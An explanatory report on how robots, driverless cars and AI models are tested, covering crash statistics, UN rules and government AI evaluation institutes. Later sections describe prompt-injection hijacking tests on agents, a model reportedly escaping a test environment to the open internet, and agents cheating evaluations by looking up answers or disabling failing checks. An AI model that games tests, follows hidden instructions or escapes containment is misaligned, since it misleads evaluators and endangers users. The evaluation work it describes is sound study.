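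IIHS found that Waymo had 76% fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco, and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. The San Francisco reduction may be smaller partly because IIHS compared Waymo with drivers across the whole urban area. Waymo adjusts its own benchmark for the neighbourhoods where its cars drive, because dense streets have more crashes. This adjustment makes the benchmark crash rate for human drivers in San Francisco much higher.

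Another objection is that Waymo's cars are new, so they should be compared with other new cars. Swiss Re, which insures other insurers, made this comparison with Waymo in a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles. In that study, as *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports, Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than the latest generation of human-driven vehicles and 92% fewer than drivers in general.

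This evidence comes from one company in a few cities, and none of it covers snow. It also tells us less about deaths than about injuries. Researchers can use serious injuries as a stand-in for deaths if driverless cars have the same mix of mild and severe crashes as human drivers, but that mix might change. Kalra and Paddock mention cyberattacks, which could make many cars fail on the same day. A long clean record is weak evidence against such a failure because the miles are no longer independent of one another.

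The evidence also came late, since most of the miles in these studies were driven after regulators had let the cars onto the road. Waymo opened its service to the public in Phoenix in 2020.

### Crash ratings, self-certification and crash reports

Older car tests avoid the problem of rare events by causing a crash every time, so a handful of tests can show how well a car protects its occupants. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, drives cars into barriers for its New Car Assessment Program, measures the forces on dummies and awards up to five stars. A car with a poor rating can remain on sale, but buyers see the stars and makers compete for them. The response robot tests work in a similar way, but their results reach a much smaller public.

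The ratings now cover some technology that prevents crashes, such as automatic emergency braking, but they still serve car buyers. A robotaxi's five-star rating for protecting its passengers is of little benefit to a cyclist.

American makers also certify for themselves that their vehicles meet NHTSA's compulsory safety standards, without waiting for the agency's approval. NHTSA can test vehicles later, investigate defects and enforce recalls. Regulators wrote the standards mostly for equipment such as brakes, lights and seat belts, when every car had a human driver. Mondaq reported that in April 2025 the government extended an exemption programme for automated vehicles to models built in the United States.

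The agency therefore relies heavily on crash reports after release. Since 2021 its Standing General Order has required named companies to report crashes in which automation was active within the previous 30 seconds. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) sets out the rules as amended from 16 June 2025. For fully automated systems, a company has five days to report a crash that involves a death, a trip to hospital, an air bag deployment, a towed vehicle or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. Less serious crashes go into a monthly report, but the company can leave one out if another vehicle hit its car and the damage was probably no more than $1,000.

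The amendment eliminated many duplicate reports and reports of trivial scrapes. NHTSA estimates companies will now spend 19,208 hours a year on reporting, down from 31,319. In May 2026 the agency sought approval to collect the reports for three more years, and it plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation.

The order still does not require companies to report how far their vehicles drive, so IIHS had to leave every company except Waymo out of its crash rates. Its researchers judged 50 crashes involving Cruise, a robotaxi company then owned by General Motors, serious enough to report to the police, but they couldn't say whether 50 was a lot without knowing Cruise's mileage.

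NHTSA argues that the order is an early warning system for defects and was never meant to produce "apples-to-apples" scorecards. The agency says that adding mileage would change the order's purpose and increase the burden, and that investigators can ask for the figure when they need it. This approach works for finding faulty cars, since one alarming crash may be enough to start an investigation, but it leaves the public unable to compare operators. The burden is also a weak reason not to require mileage from robotaxi operators, who presumably know how far their own cars travel, though it is a stronger one for makers of driver assistance systems, whose customers own the cars.

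Teoh and colleagues warn that their method of reading reports by hand will become unsustainable as fleets grow. NHTSA already expects 9,574 reports a year, including those on driver assistance. A monthly mileage figure would let outsiders calculate at least a rough crash rate for each fleet, though someone would still need to read all the reports.

### The United Nations rules of 2026

On 24 June 2026 a UN forum on vehicle regulations adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems, in two texts. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale, as in Europe and Japan. A Global Technical Regulation with similar requirements can also suit countries where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The United States supported the rules, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026),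 but NHTSA would have to write its own regulation to make them binding there.

The drafters did not try to find one decisive test. A maker has to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe enough to release. It draws on tests, an audit of the company's safety management and a plan for monitoring after release. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) contrasts this with "a single, bright-line performance metric". Each kind of evidence makes up for a weakness in another:

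| Evidence | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Track tests | Mistakes in dangerous situations, with the real vehicle | Anything the testers did not stage |
| Simulation | Mistakes across thousands of variations | Anything the simulator gets wrong |
| Trials on public roads | Problems nobody planned for | Rare failures |
| Audit of safety management | A company that ignores or loses track of hazards | Bad driving by a well-run company |
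| Monitoring in service | Rare failures, given enough miles | Harm that occurs before the pattern is clear |

Simulation can solve only part of the mileage problem. A computer can drive 275 million miles without endangering anyone, but if the simulator can reproduce the situations behind only 80% of a vehicle's fatal failures, no amount of simulated driving will reveal the other 20%. The UN rules therefore require makers to show that their virtual tests are credible. NIST wants its physical vehicle for a similar purpose.

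The UN requires driverless vehicles to be at least as safe as a competent human driver. This is stricter than the standard used in the crash studies above, which compare Waymo with all drivers, including drunk, tired and distracted ones. Waymo has used a model of an unimpaired, attentive driver in some of its other research, but says it can't easily turn that model into a crash rate because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state. A fleet could therefore crash far less often than the human average without showing that it meets the UN's standard.

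The maker also produces most of the evidence. An authority can inspect the company's process, demand more tests or refuse approval, but it needs considerable expertise to tell a sound safety case from one that is only well written. NIST's simulator would help, because an authority could run its own scenarios without relying on the maker's results. A safety case is also of little use for comparing vehicles. A bomb squad can see from test results that one robot climbs a 40-degree slope and another 35, but if two driverless cars are both approved, the approval doesn't show which is safer.

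The rules took roughly ten years to finish. Expert groups also had to review the existing rulebook, much of which assumes a driver, and by June they had submitted 92 amendments to 88 regulations (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, welcomed the rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), but called them a beginning, not "the definitive validation of this technology".

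### Weather and moving targets

Measurement institutes outside the United States have concentrated on narrower problems. Britain's National Physical Laboratory has worked with the Met Office, the national weather service, on ways to assess vehicle sensors in bad weather such as rain and fog. This problem suits a measurement institute because laboratories already know how to measure rainfall and visibility. Testers can therefore measure how much a sensor's range drops when visibility falls to 100 metres, whereas NIST has no comparable reference for judging whether a vehicle made a good decision at a junction.

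The AstaZero proving ground in Sweden belongs to RISE, a state research institute that also maintains many of the country's measurement references. AstaZero has written open-source software that coordinates the vehicles and robotic targets in a test. EVMagz reports that AstaZero and the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute used the software on the Virginia Smart Road, the first such use in the United States. In one demonstration, an automated truck turned left at a junction while a pedestrian dummy moved into its path, and no human controlled either one.

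Such a test is repeatable only if the timing is consistent. If the dummy starts half a second late at one laboratory, the truck may already have passed, and that laboratory will have tested a different situation from the others. Shared software lets laboratories copy the movements in a scenario, just as a drawing lets them copy a staircase.

### Staging the same danger again and again

The strength of a fixed scenario is that it makes a rare event common. A vehicle's overall death rate is a sum over all the situations it meets:

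deaths per mile = Σ (how often the situation occurs per mile × chance of a fatal failure when it does)

If a child runs out from behind a parked van once in a million miles, and a car hits and kills the child in one of every thousand such cases, this situation adds one death per billion miles. By the 3/p rule, a fleet would need to drive about 3 billion miles without such a death to show that the risk was no higher. On a track with a dummy, the car would need about 3,000 runs without a hit. A test crew could do that with a lot of work, and would probably find a serious weakness, such as hitting the dummy one time in ten, on the first afternoon.

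The test crew can also present every maker's car with the same child, van and light, which never happens in traffic. The test puts nobody at risk and is cheap enough to repeat after a software update, when the old software's record may no longer be a good guide.

Calculating a driverless car's risk on the road from track tests requires three things that the tests cannot supply: a complete list of dangerous situations, an estimate of how often each occurs, and some assurance that the car reacts to a dummy as it would to a child. An error in any of them carries over into the calculated risk. If the list omits a situation, for example, the calculation leaves out the deaths it causes.

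Practice is also a bigger problem than it was in the stair test. A driving system trained on 80 published scenarios may have learned to brake only for a dummy of a certain height approaching from the right at a certain speed. Testers can vary the speeds, angles and weather without announcing them, but then two cars may face tests of different difficulty, and each variation needs enough runs to give a reliable result. NIST plans to publish its scenarios, which will help developers find faults early but will also make good scores less informative.

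Crash records help testers choose scenarios, but most describe the mistakes of human drivers, and driverless cars can make different ones. Teoh and colleagues recall a case in which another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit the pedestrian and then dragged them. A track test based on ordinary pedestrian crashes would have checked whether the car braked before the impact, but probably not whether it detected that someone was underneath it afterward.

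## How do government AI evaluation institutes work today?

Governments began setting up AI evaluation institutes in 2023. Most of them can test a company's unreleased model only if the company agrees. Some belong to organisations that already test robots or vehicles:

| Institute | Where it sits | Power to demand a test | Related robot or vehicle testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI (US) | NIST | None | Elsewhere in NIST |
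| AI Security Institute (UK) | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | None | None in the institute |
| AI Office (EU) | European Commission | Yes | None in the office |
| INESIA (France) | A partnership of four public bodies | None of its own | LNE, one of the four |
| AI Safety Institute (Singapore) | Nanyang Technological University | None | The university's driverless-vehicle test centre |

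### Three names in three years

The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute within NIST in 2023. Leading AI companies had promised to share details of their models with it, but no law required them to. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into CAISI. According to IFP, a Washington think tank, the new mandate put more weight on national security and foreign models. President Trump's executive order of 29 September 2026 gave the institute its third name, and NIST then began using the term "super intelligence" in its communications.

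NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre as industry's main government contact for testing commercial systems. CAISSI signs voluntary agreements with developers, leads unclassified evaluations of dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, and checks foreign models for hidden malicious behaviour. It must also guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad and help secure US dominance of international standards. The response robot team had no comparable duty to promote one country's products, so foreign readers have some reason to examine CAISSI's methods closely when it reports that Chinese models do worse than American ones.

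The centre has struggled to keep a director. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that in April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former researcher at the AI company Anthropic, four days into the job. Chris Fall took over and resigned in July. In August, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to Lutnick, citing press reports that the White House had forced out both directors (Khanna, 2026). But a Commerce Department official said everyone had understood from the start that Fall's appointment was temporary, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026).

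NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head. Commerce officials said in July that they expected to name a permanent director within weeks. The permanent post was still vacant in early November, according to an Associated Press report published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

### Ten million dollars a year

The same report puts the centre's allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Transformer reports a smaller gap, with the British institute getting almost six times as much, because it also counts a $10 million loan to the American centre from a federal technology fund. Spread over two years, the loan brings the American total to about $15 million a year. Both comparisons imply a British budget of roughly $80–90 million.

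IFP estimates that a technical employee costs the centre about $350,000 a year, including overhead. At that rate, $10 million would pay for 28 people and leave almost nothing for computing. The robot team's division at NIST had about twice that budget in 2014 and far fewer products to keep up with.

For fiscal year 2027 the administration requested $27 million. IFP thinks that $26 million would cover basic evaluations, and that the centre would need $84 million to carry out all its tasks under the administration's AI Action Plan. IFP checked its estimates against staffing at peer institutes, including the British one, which helps explain why the larger figure is close to the British budget. It also calculates that the US would spend $850 million a year if it devoted the same share of government spending to its institute as Britain does. That comparison is less useful, since testing a model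 doesn't cost more in a country with a larger government.

### How the centre gets access, and what it tests

An AI developer gives the evaluators access to a model, often before its public release, and the terms of that access determine what they can find out. In slides from March, NIST (2026) lists memoranda of understanding with frontier labs, the UK institute and the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the federal government's purchasing. The memoranda can provide access before and after release. They can also waive the developer's terms of service so that testers can try to defeat a model's safeguards without violating them.

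Evaluators share the results confidentially with developers to help them improve their safeguards. Outsiders have trouble finding out even which companies have signed testing agreements. In May 2026, according to Transformer, the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft without explanation.

The slides describe four kinds of evaluation:

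- general ability in software engineering, reasoning and mathematics;
- abilities with both civilian and military uses in cyber operations, chemistry and biology;
- quick assessments of new Chinese models;
- the security of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as email.

The agent tests most resemble a test arena. The centre built a copy of an office software suite and used language models to fill it with thousands of realistic files. An agent working there might open a message in which an attacker has hidden an instruction, for example to send the user's documents elsewhere. An agent that follows the instruction has been hijacked. The centre has published its improved code for these tests, so other evaluators can run them.

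A fixed list of attacks makes a model look safer than it is, because real attackers change their approach when one fails. The centre therefore wrote a program that evolves attacks by keeping the attempts that work best, varying them and trying again. The centre measures how much of this effort it takes to break each model. Unlike the fixed slope of a staircase in a robot test, the difficulty of this test adapts to the model. This makes the test more realistic, but the score also depends on how good the search program is.

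Outside organisations build some of the tests. Scale AI, a company that sells testing services, signed a research agreement with the institute in February 2025, and its first benchmark appeared 20 months later. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. The government chose the subject, and experts selected the questions. Scale tested roughly 30 models on it. They generally answered about half the questions correctly, and the best model answered about 67% correctly. Models often identified that a question could have a harmful use but answered it anyway.

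Twenty months is short compared with the six or seven years that some robot tests took to become standards, but DualChem has not had to pass a ballot. Scale also keeps the questions secret to stop developers from training on them, so outsiders can't check them for errors as they could a drawing of a staircase.

The benchmark is meant to help measure uplift, the extra ability that a model gives its user. A score for correct answers is at best indirect evidence of uplift, because it doesn't show what a novice could have done without the model. In November 2026 the centre issued draft guidance on the problem, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which is open for comment until 22 February 2027.

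### Who uses the American results

The regular users of the centre's work are other parts of the government. The centre chairs a task force on AI and national security whose members include the departments responsible for defence, energy and homeland security, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. The members contribute specialist knowledge and receive the findings. The agreement with GSA most resembles the robot cases. NIST says it will support evaluation when the government buys AI for its USAi service, so a federal agency could one day compare models as a bomb squad compares robots.

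The government made its largest AI decisions of 2026 through other channels. In June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not check nationalities in real time, so it shut both models off worldwide until it had negotiated with the administration, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models*. Transformer reports that Fall had been briefed on the model's abilities and that the centre seems to have tested it days earlier, but that the centre's evaluations had little influence on the outcome, which the article attributes to rivalry among people close to the president.

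Transformer adds that many people consider the centre's technical staff among the best in Washington. But unlike the robot team's results, the centre's results had no buyers waiting for them in June, and no official was required to act on them.

### What the centre has stopped publishing

The centre's public reporting changed in June. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays a Wall Street Journal report that administration officials had told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government put a new executive order into effect. The Associated Press's statement in November that the centre "has stopped publishing its research" is too broad.

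Yet NIST's list of releases includes several from after that date. The centre assessed GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and worked with the UK institute to assess Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It also published guidance on handling incidents during training and testing, followed by the draft on uplift. These later assessments name only Chinese models, so the public still gets some findings about foreign competitors but apparently none about the American models that most Americans use.

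Even the reports on Chinese models seem to have become narrower. The AI Action Plan called for the centre to study whether these models repeat Communist Party positions and, where appropriate, to publish the results. In his letter, Khanna cites reports that the latest evaluations leave this out and asks Lutnick whether such tests will continue.

Republicans have objected as well. In a June letter to the White House, Budd (2026), a senator from North Carolina, asked officials to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that good public research makes American companies more competitive by helping them build better models and benchmarks. The letter was addressed to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier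 AI Models*, 2026).

### Reporting to the White House

Kratsios and Cairncross were already helping to run the centre. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report by the news site The Information in which a senior Commerce official says that around April Lutnick invited the two to co-manage it. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official said that poor coordination with the Commerce Department made it necessary to bring the centre's leaders closer to where the administration decides AI policy.

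Four weeks later, the Associated Press described a looser arrangement. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that the White House could politicise judgements about cyberattacks or biological weapons, and soften or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others think the move could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

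The White House did not answer the agency's specific questions about the centre. It said in a statement that Trump had set up a "Super Intelligence Force" and commissioned his council of science advisers to write a report on risks.

The events of 2026 partly support both views. The centre had little influence in June while it reported through NIST and Commerce, so reporting directly to the president's advisers might get its findings read. But the White House had also removed one director, and the administration ordered the centre to stop publishing. The centre could easily gain influence inside the government while the public learns less about its findings. Similar secrecy would have made the robot tests nearly useless to scattered robot buyers.

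### Britain's AI Security Institute

The British government set up its institute in 2023 within what is now its science and technology ministry, and changed "Safety" to "Security" in the name in February 2025. The institute has more than three times as many staff as the American centre, according to Transformer, but like that centre it has no direct regulatory powers. It depends on developers' cooperation for access to unreleased models.

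The institute is better connected within its own government. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre and contributes its findings to regulation. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. In September 2025, a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the communications intelligence agency, became its interim director. The institute is therefore close to political power too, and much of its influence seems to come from personal ties that a change of government could break.

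The British institute's work is easiest to see in system cards, the documents in which developers describe how a new model performed in tests. Transformer found that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable each listed several weaknesses discovered by the British institute and none discovered by the American centre. This is a rough measure, since developers decide what goes into a card and the American centre shares its results in confidence. Still, it suggests that developers are among the main users of the British tests. They learn about a fault in time to fix it, much as robot makers did when their scouting robots broke on landing.

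The institute worked without that kind of relationship in its joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July 2026. Khanna's letter quotes the assessment's finding that the model's safeguards "did not prevent it from attempting cyber exploit development". According to the letter, the model escaped from another group's test environment in August and reached the open internet. A stair-climbing robot on a safety rope can do little harm beyond the staircase, but an institute that tests a model's hacking ability has to make sure the model can't use it on anyone outside the test.

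### The European Union's powers to test

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, can draw on legal powers as well as developers' voluntary cooperation. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can demand documents from the maker of a general-purpose model. If these don't settle whether the company is complying, or if the Commission suspects a serious risk across the EU, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to evaluate it. It can ask for access through the model's programming interface or by other technical means, including source code. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Act set August 2026 as the start date for these enforcement powers.

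This puts the office closer to a regulator such as NHTSA than to NIST. Makers of the most capable models must evaluate them and reduce serious risks, and the office mostly checks what they have done. Even with legal access, the office still has to find good test methods that would stand up to a company's objections, and a company facing a fine has a strong reason to object.

### Laboratories that also test robots and vehicles

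NIST tests both robots and AI models, so it is the obvious place to look for any benefit that experience with robots brings to AI testing. However, its robot engineers and AI evaluators work in different units. The March 2026 slides on NIST's AI work cover the centre and the Information Technology Laboratory, which has its own AI evaluation programme, but don't mention the robot tests. No public record seems to show staff moving from the robot team to the centre.

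NIST has applied part of this procedure to AI. In its "zero drafts" pilot project, the Information Technology Laboratory writes an early version of an AI standard and collects comments on it, with plans to then submit it to a standards organisation. The robot team did much the same when it brought tested prototypes to ASTM. As of March 2026, the project had published outlines on two subjects, testing and the documentation of models and data, but had not yet written the full drafts.

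The centre more often publishes guidance itself. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST asked for comments on draft guidance meant to make AI evaluations more valid, transparent and reproducible. Such guidance appears faster than a consensus standard, but nobody outside NIST votes on it, so its publication is weaker evidence that developers and users accept it.

France's AI evaluation institute, INESIA, has a closer connection to robot testing. It was announced in early 2025 as a partnership of existing bodies, with no legal status of its own. Its members include LNE, the national metrology and testing laboratory; ANSSI, the cybersecurity agency; Inria, the computer science institute; and PEReN, a government team that analyses digital platforms. LNE had already been evaluating AI for years, including translation software and robots. It helped run ROSE, a contest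 for weeding robots, and coordinated METRICS, a European project that used robot competitions to develop repeatable measurements.

LNE therefore brought people to INESIA who knew how to design fair trials for machines that learn. It is less clear how much of that practice is used in tests of advanced language models. A weeding contest has an agreed goal, and people can count the surviving weeds, but evaluators often disagree about which chatbot answers are dangerous.

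Nanyang Technological University in Singapore hosts both a test centre for driverless vehicles and the country's AI safety institute. The vehicle centre, CETRAN, has a track with traffic lights, bus stops and artificial rain. The transport authority uses assessments there when it decides whether a vehicle may begin trials on public roads. In 2024 the government named the university's Digital Trust Centre as the AI safety institute.

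Singapore probably chose the Digital Trust Centre more for its existing work on privacy and trustworthy software than because of the presence of a vehicle track. There is no public evidence that the institute took methods or staff from CETRAN. CETRAN's work was linked to a regulator, but no Singaporean authority requires a language model to pass the institute's tests before release.

### Joint tests across countries

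The US government hosted the first meeting of an international network of these institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. In a pilot, the US, UK and Singapore institutes all tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model Meta had released for anyone to download. They found that small differences in method could change the results.

Comparing AI test results between institutes raises the same problem as repeating a factory robot test in a second laboratory, but with fewer possible causes for a difference. Two robots of the same type can differ in wear or calibration, but every institute can run an exact copy of a downloadable model, so a difference in scores must come from the testers' set-up or from chance. A closed model is harder to use for this comparison because its developer may change it between tests.

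Singapore led a larger exercise in 2025, in which institutes tested two models in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. Safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker in languages other than English. The exercise also showed that a literal translation of a test can miss what is offensive or illegal in another country. A third round that year tested agents, covering leaked information, fraud and cyberattacks.

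The network has since renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science. NIST lists the network's key practices and open questions for evaluation among its releases. Members can compare methods and rerun one another's tests, but the network has no equivalent of ASTM's ballot, so an institute that dislikes a shared method can keep using its own.

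## Which measurement techniques carry over to AI models?

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has agreed on a guide for independent evaluators, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, which appeared in July 2026. It builds on NIST AI 800-2, the draft guidance on benchmarks from January. NIST wrote the draft for technical staff at organisations that test AI systems, and it covers choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results.

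Robot testers would find much of this advice familiar, such as recording the exact system under test, repeating trials and reporting the uncertainty of the result. But the network's guide mainly covers automatically scored tests of what a model can do. It leaves out tests of safeguards and of a model's tendency to behave badly, and it refers readers elsewhere for most of what is specific to testing agents. The robot courses are also less helpful in these areas.

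### Settings in place of parts

The International Network asks evaluators to keep the AI equivalent of a robot's configuration record, listing the model version, the company that runs it, the exact version of the test code, the prompts, the scoring rules, and settings such as how much the model reasons before it answers. They should also note whether the developer's safeguards were on.

Two providers can get different results from the same downloadable model. One may store the model's numbers at lower precision, or limit how much text the model can take in at once. The guide advises evaluators to try a few questions first and investigate if the scores are far from published ones. Evaluators have less information about a closed model. They can see when a robot has lost an arm, but when they test a closed model over the internet, they see only a version name and have to trust that nothing behind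 it has changed.

Repeating a test on a model may not produce the same answer, even with a perfect record of how the test was run. Evaluators can set the model's "temperature", which controls the randomness in its word choice, to zero. The answers still vary, partly because providers process requests in batches.

Robot teams have to keep one configuration for the whole set of tests, but AI evaluators can have good reasons to break this rule. To measure how well a model can hack, they may ask for a version without safeguards, but they need the safeguards on to measure how often it refuses dangerous requests. Both results are useful, but no customer will use a model that has both scores. Similarly, a model may get a top mathematics score with long reasoning and a low price per question with short reasoning, but not both at once. A buyer needs at least one set of results that all come from the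 same settings.

### An expert driver for a language model

The AI counterpart of the developer's expert driver is elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's best performance. Evaluators may reword unclear instructions, allow more reasoning, or look for a phrasing that the model doesn't refuse. Without this work, a model may score low only because it misread the question.

A robot maker nearly always wants a high score. An AI company also wants a high score on a mathematics test, but it may prefer a low one on a test of whether its model can help someone make a weapon, because a high score could delay the release. Institutes therefore need their own skilled staff to operate the model, at least in tests of dangerous abilities.

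A robot's driver may also practise on the same stairs that testers will use to score the robot. Evaluators who choose a prompt for an AI model using the same questions they score it on will get a misleadingly high score. If the model has an 80% chance of answering each of 50 questions correctly whichever prompt they use, the best of 20 prompts will still score about 90% by luck.

The International Network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a starting point, it recommends splitting the questions into three separate sets: two to five questions for first experiments, 70–80% of the total for tuning the prompts, and 20–30% for the final score. A benchmark of 200 questions would leave about 50 for the final score.

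Under the guide, evaluators can use different prompts for different models when the aim is to find each model's best performance, but they should mark every model the same way. Similarly, robot drivers all climbed the same stairs but could each use their own technique.

### Ten answers to the same question

Evaluators with only fifty questions may ask each one ten times, but the 500 answers give less information than answers to 500 different questions would. Tests of response robots had a similar problem, because thirty climbs in one afternoon may all go better than they would on another day.

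Suppose the model gets 80% of the 500 answers right. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in that score, is roughly

standard error = √( [p × (1 − p) / (n × m)] × [1 + (m − 1) × ρ] )

Here p is the score, n = 50 is the number of questions and m = 10 is the number of runs per question. The correlation ρ measures how alike the results on the same question are. It is 0 if one result says nothing about the next, and 1 if the model always gets a given question right or always gets it wrong. The 95% range extends about two standard errors on either side of the score:

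| Correlation between runs (ρ) | Equivalent number of independent answers | 95% range around 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | ±3.5 points |
| 0.5 | 91 | ±8.2 points |
| 1 | 50 | ±11.1 points |

With a correlation of 0.5, asking each question 100 times would require ten times as many answers but narrow the range only from ±8.2 to ±7.9 points. Adding 50 new questions would require twice as many answers and narrow it to ±5.8 points.

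The right range depends on the claim. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* introduces NIST AI 800-3, a companion to the draft on benchmarks. It distinguishes benchmark accuracy, the score on these particular questions, from generalised accuracy, the score the model would get across all similar questions. If the correlation is 1, the evaluators know the benchmark accuracy exactly, because the model never varies. The ±11.1 points apply to the generalised accuracy, which readers of the score usually want to know. NIST found that some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy.

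NIST's report also demonstrates a statistical model that estimates each question's difficulty and each AI model's ability. NIST tried it on results from 22 AI models and three benchmarks, and in many cases it gave narrower ranges. It requires more assumptions, although evaluators can check some of them.

Putting every question in the same format adds an error that evaluators can't detect, or remove by asking more questions. If other sensible formats would typically move the score by 4 points up or down, a margin of error of ±8.2 points grows to about ±11.

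Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that repeated runs also matter because an average can hide how a system fails. Suppose two agents each succeed 80% of the time. One always completes the same 80% of its tasks and always fails the rest, while the other has an 80% chance of completing each task. If testers applied the staged pass rule for response robots to each task separately, the first agent would pass on 80% of tasks and the second on about 20%. The first agent's owner can give the tasks it always fails to someone else, but the second agent's owner can't do this without knowing which task will fail next.

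The Princeton researchers tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs, with five attempts at each task. They measured how consistent the agents were, how well they coped with changed conditions, whether they could tell when they were likely to fail, and how serious their failures were. Accuracy rose steadily among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, but overall reliability improved only slightly. Agents often handled server timeouts well but failed when someone rephrased a request.

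Five attempts are too few to judge a single task, since an agent with an 80% chance of success on each attempt will succeed all five times in about a third of cases. The researchers also call their findings preliminary, and the newest of the 14 models is now about a year old. Still, they make a good case against treating the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and precision, as they say the draft does, because the buyer of an agent that will work unsupervised is paying partly for consistency.

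### Learned stairs and memorised answers

A robot that has practised on the test stairs can climb stairs, and the climb is itself an example of the ability the buyer wants. A correct answer to a chemistry question is only indirect evidence of the knowledge or reasoning that normally produces it. A model that has memorised the answers to 500 such questions would also get them right, but may have learned nothing else.

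Contamination, the presence of test questions in a model's training data, can happen without dishonesty. Developers train models on enormous amounts of internet text, which can include published benchmarks and discussions of them.

An agent with internet access can also look up the answer during the test. CAISI, as the American centre was then called, treated this as a separate problem because it can affect questions that are newer than the model. In a hacking test based on old competitions, OpenAI's GPT-5 found an online walkthrough of the challenge and submitted the answer from it. In a programming test, OpenAI's o3 looked up a later version of the software in which the bug was already fixed.

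Agents also exploit gaps in automatic marking. One agent was supposed to use a particular security flaw to put a server into an endless loop, but instead it flooded the server with random data until the server stopped responding. Another disabled a failing check instead of fixing the bug. NIST found successful cheating of this kind in at least 4.8% of the logs from the security-flaw test, and in 0.3% or less of the logs from each of the other two benchmarks.

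Attempts to cheat are much more common than successes. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that every model it examined tried to cheat some of the time. When AISI asked the models about it afterwards, they called their behaviour wrong in fewer than half of cases.

The robot tests filmed each trial, which was a good defence against cheating. AI evaluators can keep the transcript, the full record of what a model wrote and did. AISI reviews transcripts by hand for all the capability results it publishes, and says that to the best of its knowledge no cheating has inflated them. It also uses an AI monitor to search for suspicious runs, although the monitor may miss some. Transcripts can also reveal other faults. Princeton University researchers used them to find that AI customer service agents most often broke the rules by making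 wrong charges and refunds, which the final scores would not have shown.

### Tests on data the developer never sees

NIST is also trying to prevent contamination by keeping the test data secret from developers. Its *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026) describes a programme of tests that started in July 2026. NIST's Technology Test and Evaluation Division runs the tests in a closed environment.

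Organisations can take part as data providers or model providers. Data providers contribute an original dataset and a task that matters to them, and learn how leading models perform on it. Model providers submit a model and learn how it compares with others. FEMA's rescue teams had a similar role to data providers when they supplied the requirements for the robot courses, but NIST's engineers still had to build the apparatus.

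The first three tests all ask a model to interpret images. NIST's *AITE Overview* sets out the tasks, and NIST's *AITE Test Results* gives the scores of the single model that NIST had tested at the launch. A lower score is better in each case:

| What the model has to decide | Number of trials | Score | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a chart shows one quantum dot (a tiny structure that traps electrons), two or none | 641 | 0.27 | 0.24–0.30 |
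| Whether a list of genetic variants matches an image of the genome | 10,000 | 0.561 | 0.549–0.572 |
| Whether three video frames show a public safety event | 3,000 | 0.069 | 0.031–0.104 |

The genome score is the easiest to interpret. It averages two error rates, one for rejecting correct lists and one for accepting incorrect ones, so random guessing would score 0.5. The model did slightly worse than that, and the range is too narrow for chance to explain the difference. But NIST identifies the model only as "Example Model 1", an open-source model from autumn 2025, so these first results are mainly useful for showing that the system works.

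NIST plans to name the models in later results and state the uncertainty of each score. This would give buyers more information than the aggregated results it plans for humanoid robots. NIST aims to have hundreds of tasks in the long term. It warns in *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* that until there are many more tasks, nobody should expect a model to perform similarly on new data.

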